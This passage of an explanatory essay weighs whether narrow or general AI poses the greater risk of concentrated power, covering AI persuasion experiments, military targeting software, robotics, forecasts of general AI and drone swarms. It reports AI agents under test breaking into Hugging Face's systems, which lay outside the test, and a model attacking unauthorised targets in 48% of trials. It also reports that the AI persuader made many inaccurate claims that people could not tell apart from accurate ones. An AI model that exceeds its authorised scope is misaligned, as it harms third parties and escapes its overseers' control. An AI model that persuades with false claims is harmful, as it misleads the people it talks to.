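|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, voted on which proposals to argue for, got about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. After they lost to the AI, 43 of them came back for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they practised against it and saw what it would have said in their old conversations. Coaching reduced the AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1, when each group is compared with the AI in the same experiment.

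The AI's lead disappeared only when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater. Normally it answered in under a second with about 300 words, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the restriction. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

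In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a control conversation, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from the first three experiments again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months. The participants had also agreed to take part, whereas most voters won't spend 15 minutes discussing policy with software run by someone they don't know.

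Reaching people is probably a bigger obstacle than persuading them. Talking to 10 million voters for 14 minutes each would take about 2.3 million hours, or nearly 1,200 people working full-time for a year. A rich political party could already hire that many. AI would make the work cheaper and somewhat more effective, and it would replace canvassers who might refuse to spread a lie, but it wouldn't make anyone answer its messages. This is far from the power to manipulate whole nations that Critch and Krueger had in mind.

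Persuasion isn't clearly a narrow skill either. Although the AI won by volume, it needed relevant facts on ten political issues and had to answer whatever people wrote back. A specialised program might do the same for a single campaign, but the evidence so far comes from broad models.

### Targets and break-ins

Armed forces have begun to use language models to handle intelligence, as Christopher Summerfield describes in a Literary Hub extract from his 2025 book *These Strange New Minds*. The American company Palantir took over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for finding and tracking targets with AI, in 2019. Palantir's marketing videos show a language model answering questions about enemy troops and passing on a typed order for a surveillance drone to film an area.

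An advertisement is poor evidence of how well such a system works in war. The US military was reportedly using Claude in March 2026 to support the bombing of Iran, but "support" could mean anything from summarising reports to suggesting targets. Even a model that only summarises reports could influence which buildings an air force hits, though a person signs every order.

Selecting targets in large numbers doesn't require a language model. In 2024 the magazine *+972* reported that an Israeli program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. The magazine's sources said that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target, although they knew the program was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. If the report is right, a program that only rates how suspicious people seem could have wrongly marked about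 3,700 of them, which is better evidence that narrow AI is enough to pose transformational risk than anything language models have done.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and wasn't part of the test. No one had established that the agents were AGI.

### Robots that follow instructions

A traditional factory robot repeats movements an engineer programmed. Newer robots use a *vision-language-action model*, which takes in camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" and outputs the robot's next movements at least several times a second. Developers usually start with a model already trained on pictures and text from the web, so it can link the word "cup" to pictures of cups. They then train it on recordings of people steering robots by remote control.

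Some of the breadth of language models carries over to robots. In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that its robot-control model RT-2 succeeded in 62% of trials in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for its predecessor. In 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence had robots tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in their training data, although they still made frequent mistakes.

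As of 2026, robots are still more reliable when the job hardly changes. Figure, another American company, reported in 2025 that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory in about 1,250 hours of work, roughly one every 50 seconds. The robots repeated one movement at one station, with people nearby to deal with problems.

Repairing a weapon involves many different movements, and one mistake can ruin the job. Suppose a repair takes 100 steps and a robot completes each step 99% of the time, without noticing its errors. It finishes the whole repair correctly only 37% of the time:

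0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A robot that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes the whole task about 90% of the time, which is still too low for work on a jet engine. A robot that can notice and correct its mistakes needs less precision, but it also needs to understand what it is repairing.

Training data is another problem for robots. Language models learned from text that people had already written, but nobody had kept a comparable record of how people use their hands. Physical Intelligence used about 10,000 hours of robot data for its first general model, or about five years of full-time work for one person.

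These robots can do more kinds of tasks than a dogfighting program but far fewer than a mechanic. No robot in 2026 can run a weapons factory or maintain an air force without people. Mollick's definition of AGI leaves out the physical world, so a system could meet it and still be unable to change a drone's battery. A ruler with a drone army will therefore still need technicians for some time, even if the optimists are right about language models.

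### Which comes first?

Turchin's worst case required superintelligence to arrive at least several years after narrow AI that can steer a small killer drone. Such software already exists or nearly does, so whether this condition is met depends on how soon general AI follows.

The fastest forecasts leave almost no gap. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. They mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

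Their main evidence is an estimate by METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration is due to AI. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI is speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large effect by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model. They concluded that AI was advancing faster than they had thought. But such a surprising number could also be wrong, and METR said that anything from a 1.3-fold to a 3-fold overall acceleration wouldn't surprise it. Newsroom America describes the METR study as heavily redacted, which makes it hard for outsiders to check.

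Others responded less strongly. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the fast forecasts rely too much on tidy test problems. He says that data from inside OpenAI and Google shows AI handling much shorter tasks in real work, and that the gap between forecasts and reality is growing.

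Other forecasts are much slower. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The survey came well before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so its 2047 estimate deserves less weight now. The respondents were also considering a harder goal than automating research, and forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting different things.

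If the fast forecasts for general AI are right, there won't be enough time to build the drones in Turchin's scenario. If world output started at the 4.5 million drones Ukraine planned to buy in 2025 and doubled every year, the cumulative total wouldn't reach 10 billion until 2036. Smaller threats need far less time. At Ukraine's planned 2025 rate, a ruler could buy 200,000 drones to hold a capital city in just over two weeks. Narrow AI could therefore help someone take power in 2027 even if general AI arrived in 2028, and the new regime might then control the general AI as well.

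If general AI takes until the 2040s or later, narrow systems will be the main danger from AI for decades. That would give armies time to build very large drone forces and governments time to write rules for them. A deliberate slowdown could also prolong this period, because most proposals for a pause would stop companies from training more powerful general models but allow drone production to continue.

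Robotics may lag behind general software. If so, a system could for some years be better than any human strategist and still depend for everything physical on people and existing machines, including the drones that armies had already bought.

### A general model in command

A general model could direct many narrow machines. Summerfield imagines someone giving spoken orders to a swarm of drones like Lanius, which the Israeli company Elbit advertises as able to fly through buildings, find enemy fighters and blow itself up beside them. As far as he knows, Lanius doesn't use a language model. In a combined system, an officer would name an objective, and the general model would divide it into tasks, assign drones to each street and read their reports. Narrow software aboard each drone would fly it. If people started hiding under umbrellas, the general model could detect this and change the plan.

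People on both sides could cite this case, because all the machines that kill are narrow but a general model directs where they go. A simple way to decide is to imagine human staff doing the model's job and consider how much of the danger would remain.

A general model adds little to an attack on one city, since a few officers can choose which streets to target. This supports the view that narrow AI is enough. A general model could matter more to a ruler who wants to control a whole country with 10 million drones. By judging what was happening, it could reduce his 50,000 operators, some of whom might refuse orders, to a handful. It could also keep adapting for years against people who were trying to outlast it. The case of lasting rule by very few people therefore supports the critics who think generality makes the difference.

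Without the drones, the model would have to persuade people to use force for it or hack into machines that could. Any general system would be more dangerous if it gained control of large stocks of autonomous weapons, so even people who worry only about general AI have a reason to want limits on drones.

Current models would be unreliable commanders. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task goes beyond what it is allowed to do. OpenAI reports that, without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked something other than the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But thezvi complains in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that a later version of Astra solves extremely hard problems yet struggles to work out what its user wants. That combination could be worse in a weapon than incompetence.

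Developers could still train a general model to refuse to help with a coup, which they can't do with a drone's guidance software. A ruler who expected the model to refuse would look for a different one, or go back to human operators and choose them carefully.
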